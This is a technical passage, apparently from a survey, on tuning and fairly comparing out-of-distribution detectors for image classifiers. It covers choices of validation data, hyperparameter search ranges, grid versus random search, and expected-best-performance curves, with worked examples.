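A little geometry explains the gap for linear rules, which score an image by a weighted sum of its features. Let $\Delta$ be the vector from the mean of the ID data to the mean of an OOD dataset, measured in units of the data's spread. A rule fitted on that dataset scores images along $\Delta$ and separates the two means by $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ standard deviations. A rule fitted on other OOD datasets scores along their average direction, at some angle $\theta$ to $\Delta$, and separates the means by only $\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta$. The loss is

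$$\lVert\Delta\rVert(1-\cos\theta).$$

Suppose the means are two standard deviations apart, the angle is 60 degrees, and both groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread. The first rule keeps the full separation of 2 and has an AUROC of 92%. The second rule has a separation of 1 and an AUROC of 76%. Across 274 combinations of network and features on ImageNet, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps.

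The number of fitted weights matters less than whether the rule's inputs show which class an image is close to. Two rules in the paper each use 13 numbers derived from an image's distances to the classes. One sorts the distances first, which removes the information about which class each distance belongs to, and its AUROC on ImageNet falls by 2.27 points when the test dataset is new. The other leaves the distances unsorted, and its AUROC falls by 11.45 points. With unsorted distances, a rule can learn, for example, that the OOD images in one dataset lie near the class "daisy", which is useless for a dataset of street signs.

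A deployed system may also collect inputs without knowing which are OOD. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) uses such unlabelled data to choose a setting for its training method, based on how the share of flagged inputs changes. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, estimate a detector's AUROC from how clearly its scores on unlabelled data split into two groups. They learned this relationship on 150 OOD datasets and tested it on 50 others. Their method predicts how one detector will perform on different datasets. They left comparing many detectors on the same dataset to future work, so the method is not yet an established way to choose between configurations.

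### Different OOD datasets

Liang and colleagues checked whether ODIN settings tuned on one OOD dataset work on others. They tuned ODIN on each of seven datasets, two of them random noise, and tested each configuration on all seven. They concluded that the choice of tuning data seemed unimportant. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results.

The exception was cropped LSUN. Tuning on it instead of any of the others raised the share of missed images from 7.5% to 14.9% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, from 4.8% to 10.4% on shrunken LSUN scenes, and from 6.3% to 12.6% on iSUN, another set of scenes. It lowered the share from 13.8% to 8.1% on cropped LSUN itself.

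The results were identical because all six tuning sets led to the same configuration, with $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0014$. Cropped LSUN led to $\varepsilon=0$ instead, so the experiment on this network compared only two configurations. With either one, ODIN beat maximum softmax probability, which missed between 34% and 41% of the images in each of these datasets. But a rival detector that missed 10% of the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images would lose to ODIN under one choice of tuning data and beat it under the other.

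Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, turned the use of different datasets into a protocol. Each test involves three of them: a source dataset, which is ID, a validation dataset of outliers, and a target dataset of other outliers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the method on the source's training images.
2. Choose its settings and threshold so that it best separates the source's validation images from the validation outliers.
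3. Measure its accuracy at separating the source's test images from the target outliers.
4. Repeat this for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

They compared this with the usual two-dataset evaluation, in which the outliers used for fitting and testing come from the same dataset. Seven image datasets and two kinds of noise gave 46 possible pairs and 308 triplets. An ordinary neural network trained to tell source images from validation outliers was almost perfect on pairs but averaged only 68% accuracy on triplets, where guessing would give 50%. Methods with more freedom to adapt to the validation outliers generally lost more accuracy.

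Part of such a loss can come from the threshold. Shafaei and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on a threshold chosen using the validation outliers. A detector might rank the target outliers correctly and still accept many of them because the threshold is in the wrong place. This would not lower AUROC, so their figures don't directly estimate how much AUROC a detector loses on a new dataset. They do apply to a deployed system that sets its threshold using OOD examples.

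Shafaei and colleagues advise choosing datasets whose classes do not overlap and making the validation outliers as varied as possible. Rotating the datasets through the protocol's roles keeps the result from depending on one lucky pairing, but it multiplies the number of tests.

### The OpenOOD validation sets

OpenOOD v1.5 uses fixed validation sets instead of rotating them. For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the validation data consists of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. ImageNet-200 also takes its validation OOD data from OpenImage-O. Methods that retrain the network also use the validation data to choose which version of the network to keep from the training run.

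The validation OOD images share no classes with the OOD test images, but some of the test images come from the same source. Both CIFAR benchmarks take their validation OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of their two near-OOD test sets. The ImageNet benchmark takes them from OpenImage-O, which is also one of its three far-OOD test sets. This falls between tuning on held-out parts of the test datasets and tuning on different datasets. A detector can't benefit from familiar classes, but it can still benefit from familiar image quality, framing or resizing.

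The shared source can affect averages, especially those over few datasets. If it raises a detector's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet by 2 points, the CIFAR-10 near-OOD average, which covers two datasets, rises by 1 point, and the average over all six OOD datasets rises by a third of a point. Reporting the averages both with and without the dataset that shares the source is one way to check for this.

Tuning a detector's only constant on a benchmark's validation data appears to inflate its score very little. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* tuned its one-constant rule on the OpenOOD validation data and found no inflation, with a gap of −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The paper calls this sound practice for a single constant, but the finding does not extend to detectors that fit many weights. Tuning also achieved little, since the tuned rule scored 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100,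 compared with 89.13% and 80.84% for the rule without constants.

Recent papers also use these validation sets for more complicated detectors. For example, *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) selects every detector's settings by AUROC on the OpenOOD validation data, including two that it searches jointly for its own method. Tuning all detectors on the same data removes one source of unfairness, but the results may still depend on which dataset is used.

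In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading detectors on different OOD datasets from OpenOOD and measured FPR95 on each test set with two networks, a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18. The results varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change. This problem is more serious than the one Liang and colleagues found for ODIN, which beat the baseline whichever tuning set they used. Researchers who tune on only one validation dataset should therefore repeat the tuning with another before treating a small lead as real.

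### Artificial OOD data

Using artificial data avoids the need to collect OOD examples. The simplest kind is Gaussian noise, in which every pixel gets a random value. Another kind is adversarial images, which are ID images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead the classifier. The fast gradient sign method makes them in a single step by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error.

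Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN and their own detector separately on real OOD images and on adversarial ones. The table gives their AUROC results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. Maximum softmax probability, which needs no tuning, reached 79.5% on SVHN, 77.2% on Tiny ImageNet and 75.8% on LSUN.

| OOD test set | ODIN, real OOD | ODIN, adversarial | Mahalanobis, real OOD | Mahalanobis, adversarial |
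|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.9% | 72.0% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 87.6% | 83.6% | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| LSUN | 85.6% | 81.9% | 98.2% | 82.3% |

The measured gap between the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN depended heavily on the tuning data. When the tuning data changed, the Mahalanobis detector's lead on LSUN shrank from 12.6 points to 0.4. On SVHN its lead grew from 4.5 points to 12.4, because ODIN fell more than the Mahalanobis detector did and ended up below maximum softmax probability.

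Lee and colleagues say that their detector maintains its performance when tuned without OOD data. That was true of their DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where AUROC fell by at most 0.5 points on any dataset, but the ResNet results above contradict the claim. This may be because adversarial images still show the familiar classes, so layer weights that pick up small pixel changes may not be good at recognising unfamiliar objects or scenes.

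Even so, some researchers prefer this kind of tuning because it requires less knowledge of the test. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) describes its results as more realistic than those from tuning on OOD samples, and uses only adversarial images to tune the detectors that need it. A lower score is not a reason to reject a tuning method if the method with the higher score relies on data that users won't have.

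### ID data alone

Mondal and colleagues instead simulate OOD data by leaving some classes out of training. For a classifier trained on $n$ classes, their method works as follows:

1. Choose $M$ classes at random to serve as simulated OOD data, and train a new network of the same architecture on the other $n-M$ classes. Do this $N$ times with different random choices.
2. For each new network, draw $S$ samples containing equal numbers of images from the included and the left-out classes.
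3. Search for the configuration $\phi$ with the lowest average loss over all the networks and samples.
4. Repeat the process for several values of $M$. Draw fresh samples, recompute the loss of the best configuration for each $M$, and keep the configuration with the lowest loss.
5. Apply that configuration to the original network, which was trained on all $n$ classes.

If $L_{ij}(\phi)$ is the loss on sample $j$ of network $i$, the average loss in step 3 is

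$$\bar{L}_M(\phi) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,\,j} L_{ij}(\phi).$$

Mondal and colleagues use negative AUROC as the loss and search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which configuration to try next. Averaging over splits makes the choice less dependent on which classes happen to be left out. Suppose configuration A gets an AUROC of 90% on one split and 70% on another, while B gets 83% and 81%. A does better on the first split, but B has the higher average, at 82% against 80%.

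The simulation also depends on which ID images it uses. As written, the algorithm draws the simulated ID images from the data used to train the new network. Networks tend to be more confident on images they have trained on, so a configuration could do well partly by separating training images from new ones. Setting some ID images aside before retraining would prevent this. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes a similar point about an earlier method, arguing that ID data used for tuning should have been removed from the training set, even though this would probably reduce accuracy. It adds that the same CIFAR images were used both to tune and to test that method, which may have inflated the results.

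### How held-out classes compare with noise and adversarial images

Mondal and colleagues compared their method with tuning on Gaussian noise and on adversarial images, using five post-hoc detectors. ReAct, ASH and k-nearest neighbours have one setting each. VRA has three, which determine how it removes low activations, raises medium ones and caps high ones. PLF has seven and reshapes the activations with a function made of three straight segments. The table gives each detector's AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, averaged over OpenOOD's five test sets.

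| Detector | Settings | Noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 1 | 87.61% | 88.63% | 88.45% |
| ReAct | 1 | 87.16% | 84.98% | 86.56% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 1 | 71.36% | 82.55% | 82.55% |
| VRA | 3 | 82.33% | 83.18% | 85.23% |
| PLF | 7 | 84.52% | 84.16% | 86.37% |

The five detectors rank in the same order in all three columns, so the choice of tuning data does not always change a ranking, but it does change the gaps between detectors. VRA beat k-nearest neighbours by 11 points with noise as the tuning data but by less than 1 point with adversarial images.

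Noise can be a poor choice for tuning k-nearest neighbours. On iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants, the method's AUROC was 63.79% when tuned on noise, 86.37% when tuned on adversarial images and 85.99% when tuned on held-out classes. Noise looks so unlike a photograph that many values of $k$ may detect it almost perfectly, which would give little basis for choosing one that also works on plants. But ReAct did best when tuned on noise on four of the five test sets. Its inventors had also tuned it on noise for ImageNet, so a comparison that tuned every detector on noise would happen to suit ReAct.

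Held-out classes helped most with detectors that have more settings. Each detector had 27 tests across the five combinations of ID dataset and network. By the reported AUROC values, held-out classes gave the best result in 22 tests for PLF, 17 for VRA, 15 for k-nearest neighbours, 13 for ReAct and 4 for ASH. According to the paper's text, held-out classes were best in all five PLF tests on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, but its table shows this for only three.

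Counting wins can exaggerate small differences. K-nearest neighbours did best when tuned on held-out classes in all six CIFAR-10 tests, but never by more than 0.07 points. The differences for PLF were sometimes large. On CIFAR-100, with handwritten digits as the OOD data, its AUROC was 51.75% (barely better than chance) after tuning on noise and 78.71% after tuning on held-out classes.

### Choosing how many classes to hold out

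A weakness of step 4 of the method is that it compares scores from different simulations. Suppose the best configuration with 10 classes held out reaches an AUROC of 88%, and the best one with 30 held out reaches 85%. Step 4 keeps the first. But the two scores come from different networks and different simulated OOD data, so the first simulation may be easier. The higher score does not establish that the first configuration would work better on real OOD data.

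The ImageNet-200 results are consistent with this concern. Mondal and colleagues tried holding out 10, 20, 30 and 40 classes and reported the test results for each number. Comparing these with the final results shows which number the rule chose. For ASH and PLF it chose 10, and for k-nearest neighbours it chose 10 or 20, which gave identical results. In all three cases, the choice had the lowest average test AUROC, about 0.9 points below the best alternative. But for VRA the rule chose 40, which had the highest average. On ImageNet-1K its choices were more mixed, and some were among the best available.

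The paper doesn't give the simulated losses, so we can't tell from these results whether the rule picked the easiest simulation. One way to avoid this problem would be to score every candidate configuration on the same simulations, covering all the values of $M$, so that the scores differ only because of the configurations.

The same rule may also have weakened the two artificial baselines. Mondal and colleagues used it to choose among three noise levels and three strengths of adversarial change. Stronger changes are usually easier to detect, so a rule that favours a high simulated AUROC will tend to select them, even if subtler changes would lead to better settings. Held-out classes could therefore have a smaller advantage over a well-chosen noise level than reported.

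*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* used held-out classes to choose its single constant on CIFAR-100. The chosen value varied tenfold between class splits, and the tuned rule did worse than the rule without constants. Averaging over many splits should make the choice more stable, but it can't help if the held-out classes need different settings from the OOD test data.

The method also requires a lot of retraining. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten random splits for each of five values of $M$. They trained 80 on CIFAR-100, 12 on ImageNet-200 and 30 for each architecture on ImageNet-1K. They report roughly 30 minutes per experiment on their workstation. If an experiment is one training run, the CIFAR-100 networks took about 40 hours, and full ImageNet training would normally take far longer per network. All the detectors in a comparison can share the retrained networks,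 but each new architecture or training recipe needs its own. Repeating the ImageNet-1K procedure for the 56 training recipes discussed earlier would take 1,680 training runs.

### Held-out classes against OpenOOD tuning

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with tuning on OpenOOD's validation data and found the results generally comparable. On the two ImageNet benchmarks, however, tuning with held-out classes gave higher near-OOD AUROC in eight of ten comparisons and lower far-OOD AUROC in all ten. For PLF on ImageNet-1K, near-OOD AUROC rose from 76.82% to 78.08%, while far-OOD AUROC fell from 95.27% to 91.90%.

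The tuning data probably explain much of this. Left-out ImageNet classes come from the same collection as the ID data, so they resemble near-OOD data. OpenOOD's validation images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, one of the far-OOD test sets, so its tuning has an advantage on far-OOD data. The search methods may also have differed, since at least some of the OpenOOD figures are the benchmark's published results. The pattern did not appear on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the validation images come from a near-OOD source.

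These shifts changed the rankings. On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD data, switching from OpenOOD tuning to tuning with held-out classes moved VRA from second to fourth of the five detectors and PLF from fourth to second. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD data, the same switch moved PLF from second to fourth. ASH came first on ImageNet-1K and k-nearest neighbours came first on CIFAR-10 under both kinds of tuning, so those two results are more trustworthy than the order of the other detectors.

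For a general comparison, the safest choice is to tune every detector on the same validation OOD data, taken from sources that are absent from the test. Tuning on held-out classes is a useful second check if the retraining is practical. A comparison for a particular product can reasonably use held-out images from the test sources if the users have such images, for example from a scanner that a hospital plans to connect. The results then apply to that scanner and provide little evidence about how the detectors would perform on another.

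## Searching each detector's settings on equal terms

After choosing the validation data, researchers have to decide which settings to try for each detector and when to stop. A detector can lose because its search space left out a good setting, or win because researchers tried more settings for it than for the others.

Search spaces for the same detector differ widely between studies. The table shows how many configurations Gutbrod and colleagues tried for OpenMIBOOD's medical benchmarks and how many Krumpl and colleagues tried on their 56 ImageNet networks. GEN scores an input by how evenly the network spreads probability over the most likely classes. NNGuide weights a confidence score by the input's similarity to stored training images.

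| Detector | Settings | OpenMIBOOD | Krumpl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | exponent $\gamma$, number of classes $M$ | 70 | 42 |
| NNGuide | $k$, alpha | 54 | 1 |
| K-nearest neighbours | $k$ | 11 | 5 |
| ODIN | temperature, input change | 8 | 8 |
| ViM | subspace dimension | 6 | 1 |
| ReAct | percentile | 4 | 6 |
| Maximum softmax probability | none | 1 | 1 |

The OpenMIBOOD search covered 222 configurations across all 24 detectors, and 124 of them were for GEN and NNGuide. Those two detectors still ranked only 16th and 20th on near-OOD data, so a large search space doesn't guarantee a good result.

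### Writing a search space

A setting belongs in the search space if changing it can change the order of the scores. Settings that only stretch or shift the scores leave AUROC as it was, so trying them wastes the budget. They are not always easy to recognise. With the class probabilities sorted from highest to lowest, GEN's score is

$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{\gamma}(1-p_j)^{\gamma}.$$

OpenMIBOOD's brain-scan classifier has only two classes, so $p_2 = 1-p_1$ and both terms of the sum equal $(p_1(1-p_1))^\gamma$. The score is this quantity if $M=1$ and twice it otherwise. Either way, it falls as $p_1$ rises from 0.5 to 1, so it ranks images in the same order as maximum softmax probability. All 70 configurations of GEN are therefore equivalent on this benchmark. Accordingly, GEN and maximum softmax probability have the same AUROC on every brain-scan test set, with a near-OOD average of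 53.50%.

On the other benchmarks, values of $M$ above the number of classes also duplicate each other. The 70 combinations give 21 different configurations for the three-class tumour-cell classifier and 49 for the seven-class surgical classifier. ImageNet-1K is the only benchmark where all 70 are different.

Search ranges should therefore depend on the number of classes, the number of features and the size of the training set. The largest subspace dimension in ViM's grid, 256, is half of the 512 features in a ResNet-18's penultimate layer but an eighth of the 2,048 in a ResNet-50's. Expressing the range as fractions of the feature dimension would give both networks comparable options. The grid for k-nearest neighbours goes up to $k=1000$, but the brain-scan benchmark has 857 training scans, so no 1,000th neighbour exists.

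Setting $k$, the number of neighbours, to a fixed share of the training set would not work well either. The search selected 5 neighbours for the 857 brain scans (0.6%) and 200 for ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million training images (0.02%). A range from 1 to about a tenth of the training set would cover both.

The values tried for counts and temperatures should grow by a roughly constant factor, as in 1, 2, 5, 10, because going from one neighbour to two usually changes the scores more than going from 750 to 1,000. Percentiles need closer spacing near 100, because the highest activations are far apart.

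It also helps to include the value that switches a step off, such as an input change of zero. The detector can then never do worse on the validation data than its simpler version, although it still can on the test data. Gutbrod and colleagues included zero in the search for the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, and the search selected it on three of four benchmarks. For ODIN, they tried only 0.0014 and 0.0028, so the step was always on, even where skipping it might have helped.

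Researchers can also use results from earlier tasks to choose the range to search. Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, did this for optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. For each task, they sampled settings at random from a very wide range, kept the configurations whose results were within 20% of the best, and fitted a probability distribution to the values of each setting. They then drew from these distributions in later searches. They regard the distribution as part of the method and want designers of new optimisers to supply one.

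The idea would work for OOD detectors, but it would be safer to derive the ranges from benchmarks outside the comparison. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues derived their distributions largely from the same tasks they then used for the comparison.

### When the best value lies at the edge

The next table lists the values that the OpenMIBOOD search selected for the 16 settings with at least three ordered options. It includes ImageNet-1K for comparison. Bold marks the lowest or highest value tried.

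| Detector and setting | Range (number of values) | Tumour cells | Surgery | Brain scans | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis, input change | 0–0.08 (8) | **0** | 0.0014 | **0** | **0** |
| ViM, subspace dimension | 1–256 (6) | **256** | **256** | **256** | **256** |
| Residual, subspace dimension | 32–1,024 (6) | 128 | 128 | 64 | **1,024** |
| K-nearest neighbours, $k$ | 1–1,000 (11) | 5 | 50 | 5 | 200 |
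| Relation, exponent | 1–8 (5) | **8** | **8** | **8** | **1** |
| SCALE, percentile | 65–95 (7) | **65** | **65** | **95** | 85 |
| ASH, percentile | 65–95 (7) | **65** | **65** | **95** | 85 |
| ReAct, percentile | 85–99 (4) | 95 | 90 | **85** | 95 |
| DICE, percentile | 60–95 (8) | 85 | **95** | 80 | 65 |
| Energy score, temperature | 0.1–2 (5) | **2** | **0.1** | **0.1** | 0.5 |
| ODIN, temperature | 1–1,000 (4) | **1** | **1** | 10 | 10 |
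| RankFeat, temperature | 0.1–1,000 (5) | **0.1** | 10 | 1 | **0.1** |
| GEN, $\gamma$ | 0.01–10 (7) | **0.01** | **0.01** | **0.01** | **0.01** |
| GEN, $M$ | 1–200 (10) | 2 | 2 | **1** | 100 |
| NNGuide, $k$ | 1–750 (9) | **1** | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| NNGuide, alpha | 0.01–1 (6) | 0.1 | **0.01** | **0.01** | **0.01** |

Of the 64 selected values, 36 lie at an edge. These include every value selected for ViM's dimension, Relation's exponent and GEN's $\gamma$, but none of those selected for the $k$ of k-nearest neighbours. Unordered options, such as the similarity measure of the detector SHE, have no edges. The search selected cosine similarity for SHE every time.

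An edge value is a warning that a better one may lie outside the range, but some edges are harmless. Five of the 36 are values that can't go any lower: an input change of zero, $k=1$ or $M=1$. Others are close to a limit beyond which little changes. For small $\gamma$, GEN's score is approximately

$$M + \gamma\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln\big(p_j(1-p_j)\big),$$

so making $\gamma$ even smaller hardly affects the order of the images. The energy score with a temperature, $-T\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}$, similarly approaches the negative of the largest logit as $T$ falls towards zero. On the surgical videos, where the search chose $T=0.1$, its near-OOD AUROC was 40.18%. A detector that uses only the largest logit reached 40.17%.

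The edge values chosen for ViM and ASH are more worrying. The search chose the highest available dimension for ViM on all four benchmarks. Residual, which uses the same kind of subspace but no logits, could go up to 1,024, and the search chose that maximum on ImageNet-1K. For ASH and SCALE, the search chose the lowest percentile on two benchmarks and the highest on a third, so their range may be too narrow at both ends. We can't tell from the selected values how much these detectors would have gained from wider ranges, but they may rank too low compared with k-nearest neighbours, whose range extended beyond its selected values in both directions.

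The remedy is to extend the range with the same spacing and search again on the validation data. The researcher can stop when the best value lies inside the range, when it reaches a natural limit, or when a further step adds less than some small amount, such as 0.1 points of AUROC. The same rule must apply to every detector, because widening the range only for a favoured one gives it an advantage that readers of the paper will struggle to notice.

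### Grid search and random search

A grid search tries every combination of the listed values, while a random search draws combinations at random from the whole space. Random search has an advantage when only some of a detector's settings matter. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with two settings, only one of which affects the result, and a budget of nine trials. If good values make up 5% of that setting's range, a 3 × 3 grid has about a 15% chance of hitting one, because it tries only three values of the setting. Nine random trials use nine different values, so their chance is $1-0.95^9$, or 37%.

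Grid search does better than random search when there is only one setting to tune. The grid can spread all nine trials evenly over the range, which raises its chance to about 45%, while random search stays at 37%. Of the 24 detectors in OpenMIBOOD, 20 have at most one setting to tune, so a grid is a sensible choice for most of them. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) adds that random search is harder to reproduce and can miss the best option of a categorical setting.

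Grid search becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. The detector PLF has seven settings, so trying ten values for each would mean testing ten million combinations. Mondal and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation instead, which may find good settings sooner but is harder to reproduce and to run in parallel. It also has settings of its own, which can favour one detector over another.

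### What a trial costs

Most post-hoc detectors use activations that don't depend on the detector's settings, so a researcher can run the network once per image, cache the activations, and try any number of configurations on them. A ResNet-50's 2,048 penultimate activations take up 8 kilobytes per image at four bytes each. That comes to about 410 megabytes for 50,000 ImageNet validation images, plus 10.5 gigabytes for the training images, which detectors such as k-nearest neighbours need. A single matrix multiplication turns the cached activations into logits.

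Suppose the network needs 60 seconds to process the validation images, and scoring them from the cache takes one second per configuration. The 70 configurations of GEN then take 130 seconds in total, compared with 71 minutes without the cache. For some detectors, the configurations can share even more work. One search for each image's 1,000 nearest neighbours gives the scores for all 11 values of $k$, so trying all 11 takes little more time than trying one.

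Caching fails when a setting changes the network's input. ODIN alters the pixels, so each altered image has to pass through the network again. It also needs a backward pass for each temperature to compute how each pixel affects the output. Its eight configurations in OpenMIBOOD require four backward passes and eight forward passes on top of the shared first one. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, that adds up to 17 minutes in the example above. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector has the same problem unless its input change is set to zero.

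Needing gradients is not always an obstacle. GradNorm's last-layer gradients follow directly from the stored activations $h$ and the class probabilities $p$. For $C$ classes, the sum of their absolute values is

$$\sum_i |h_i| \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{C}\left|p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right|,$$

which requires no backward pass at all. RankFeat falls in between. It removes the strongest component of a feature map inside the network, so the cache must hold the whole map, and any later layers have to run again for each configuration.

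Methods that retrain the network take by far the most compute to tune. Trying ten strengths of the penalty in outlier exposure, with three random seeds each, takes 30 training runs. Post-hoc detectors need only one cache per trained network, even when researchers retune them for every training recipe.

When trials are fast, it is also tempting to score the test images during the search, since that takes only another second. Researchers can guard against this by computing test scores only after fixing every detector's configuration.

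### Four meanings of equal treatment

"Equal treatment" could mean using the authors' defaults for every detector, giving each the same number of trials or the same computing time, or searching until each stops improving. *The Effect of Hyperparameter Tuning on the Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* (Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much the choice can matter. It compared six anomaly detectors, which look for unusual records in a dataset, on 16 datasets. The table gives their average AUROC with default settings, with settings tuned on a small labelled validation set, and under oracle selection.

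| Detector | Configurations | Defaults | Tuned on validation data | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 1,200 | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 149 | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| Local outlier factor | 149 | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| Histogram-based score | 20 | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Cluster-based local outlier factor | 4,320 | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| One-class support vector machine | 750 | 77% | 75% | 88% |

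Soenen and colleagues ranked the detectors on each dataset and averaged the ranks. Isolation forest came first under every rule for choosing settings, but the other positions changed. The cluster-based detector came second under oracle selection and fifth after validation tuning, while k-nearest neighbours went from fifth to second. The one-class support vector machine did worse after tuning than with its default settings, because settings that did well on the validation set often failed on the test set. The difference between its validation and test AUROC averaged 16.4 points, compared with 3.3 for the histogram-based score.

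**Authors' defaults** need little compute and no OOD data, and they reflect what many users do. They also protect hard-to-tune detectors from badly chosen settings. But papers and software packages often disagree on what the default is, and a new detector has none until its inventors choose one. Soenen and colleagues add that defaults may come from experiments on the same datasets used in the comparison, which gives the older detector a hidden advantage. Defaults also make detectors whose best settings vary between datasets look worse than they would after modest tuning.

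**An equal number of trials** for each detector is easy to state and reproduce, and it doesn't depend on hardware. It also accounts for how hard a method is to tune, as Prabhu Teja S and colleagues found when they compared optimisers on nine tasks. On the classification tasks, with budgets of up to 16 trials, tuning only the learning rate of the optimiser Adam gave better average results than tuning all four of its settings. With larger budgets, tuning all four was better on some tasks.

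For OOD detectors, however, the same number of trials can cover very different shares of the possible settings. Eleven trials cover every value in OpenMIBOOD's grid for k-nearest neighbours but less than a sixth of the combinations for GEN. Giving every detector the same small number of trials therefore tends to favour those with few settings, while a large number gives detectors with many settings more room to improve or to overfit the validation data.

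**Equal computing time** is closer to what users pay for. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark for optimisers, recommends equal computational budgets, especially when methods have different numbers of settings. But in the caching example, 130 seconds would be enough to test all 70 configurations of GEN and not one of the ODIN configurations that alter the input, which take 240 seconds each. Some of this penalty is deserved, because ODIN is also slower once deployed. The rest depends on how well someone has programmed the search. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues reached the same conclusions whether they measured budgets in time or in trials, but the optimisers they compared took about the same time per step, whereas OOD detectors differ far more.

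**Searching until improvement stops** comes closest to measuring each detector's best performance, and caching makes it practical for most post-hoc detectors. However, the search can stop too early. If 5% of the possible configurations are better than the best one found so far, a search that stops after ten random trials without improvement has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of missing all of them. It takes 59 trials to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Longer searches also make it more likely that detectors with many settings will do well on the validation data by luck.

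When comparing cached post-hoc detectors, it is probably best to search each one's settings until its results stop improving, and to report its default result as well. Detectors that can't use the cache may need a time limit, which the paper should state. Readers with smaller budgets would also want to know how well each detector does after only a few trials, which the paper can report from the same search.

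### Performance as a function of the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the best result a researcher can expect against the number of random trials. Suppose a search has produced $N$ results, and let $\hat P(V \le v)$ be the share of them that are at most $v$. The best of $n$ independent trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ are, which has a probability of $\hat P(V \le v)^n$. The expected best is therefore

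$$\hat E[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\right),$$

where the sum runs over the different values observed.

Take a detector whose five configurations have validation AUROCs of 70, 72, 75, 80 and 88. With one trial, each is equally likely, so the expected result is their average, 77.0. With three trials, the best is 88 unless all three trials land on the other four, so its probability is $1-(4/5)^3 = 61/125$. The probabilities of the others follow in the same way:

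$$\frac{1\cdot 70 + 7\cdot 72 + 19\cdot 75 + 37\cdot 80 + 61\cdot 88}{125} = 82.6.$$

This formula allows the same configuration to come up more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that it underestimates the expected best on average when the $N$ results are a sample from a larger search space. In one of their simulations, with 25 results for each of two text classifiers, the error was large enough to reverse the order of the two. Their unbiased version averages over all sets of $n$ different results. If $v_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest result, it is

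$$\hat U_n = \sum_{j=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, v_{(j)}.$$

There are ten possible sets of three trials. The best result is 75 in one set, 80 in three and 88 in six, so the expected best is 84.3.

| Trials | Dodge and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 82.6 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| 5 | 85.0 | 88.0 |

The second version suits OOD detectors with small grids particularly well. If the five configurations are the whole grid, and a user would try them in random order without repeats, its values are exact for those validation scores. Neither version works for Bayesian optimisation, because each trial depends on the earlier ones.

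A curve of these values can replace the single number that papers usually report. The curve for maximum softmax probability is flat because more trials don't change its score. If that score were 82 in this example, it would beat the other detector at a budget of one or two trials and lose to it at three or more. Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossing between two real text classifiers, where logistic regression was better than a convolutional network for budgets of up to about ten trials and worse for larger ones.

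The horizontal axis can also show time. In another of their experiments, which of three word representations performed best depended on whether the budget was under two hours, up to a day or as long as ten days. For detectors, the time should include the shared forward pass, which runs once, before the first trial. The same plot can show each detector's default settings as a single point. A curve that has flattened suggests that further search would add little.

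These curves describe validation results, but a comparison of detectors should rest on test results. The same weights work for both, as long as the configurations stay in order of their validation scores. Suppose the five configurations have test AUROCs of 71, 73, 74, 82 and 81. With three trials, the selected configuration has an expected test AUROC of

$$0.1\cdot 74 + 0.3\cdot 82 + 0.6\cdot 81 = 80.6,$$

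compared with 84.3 on the validation data.

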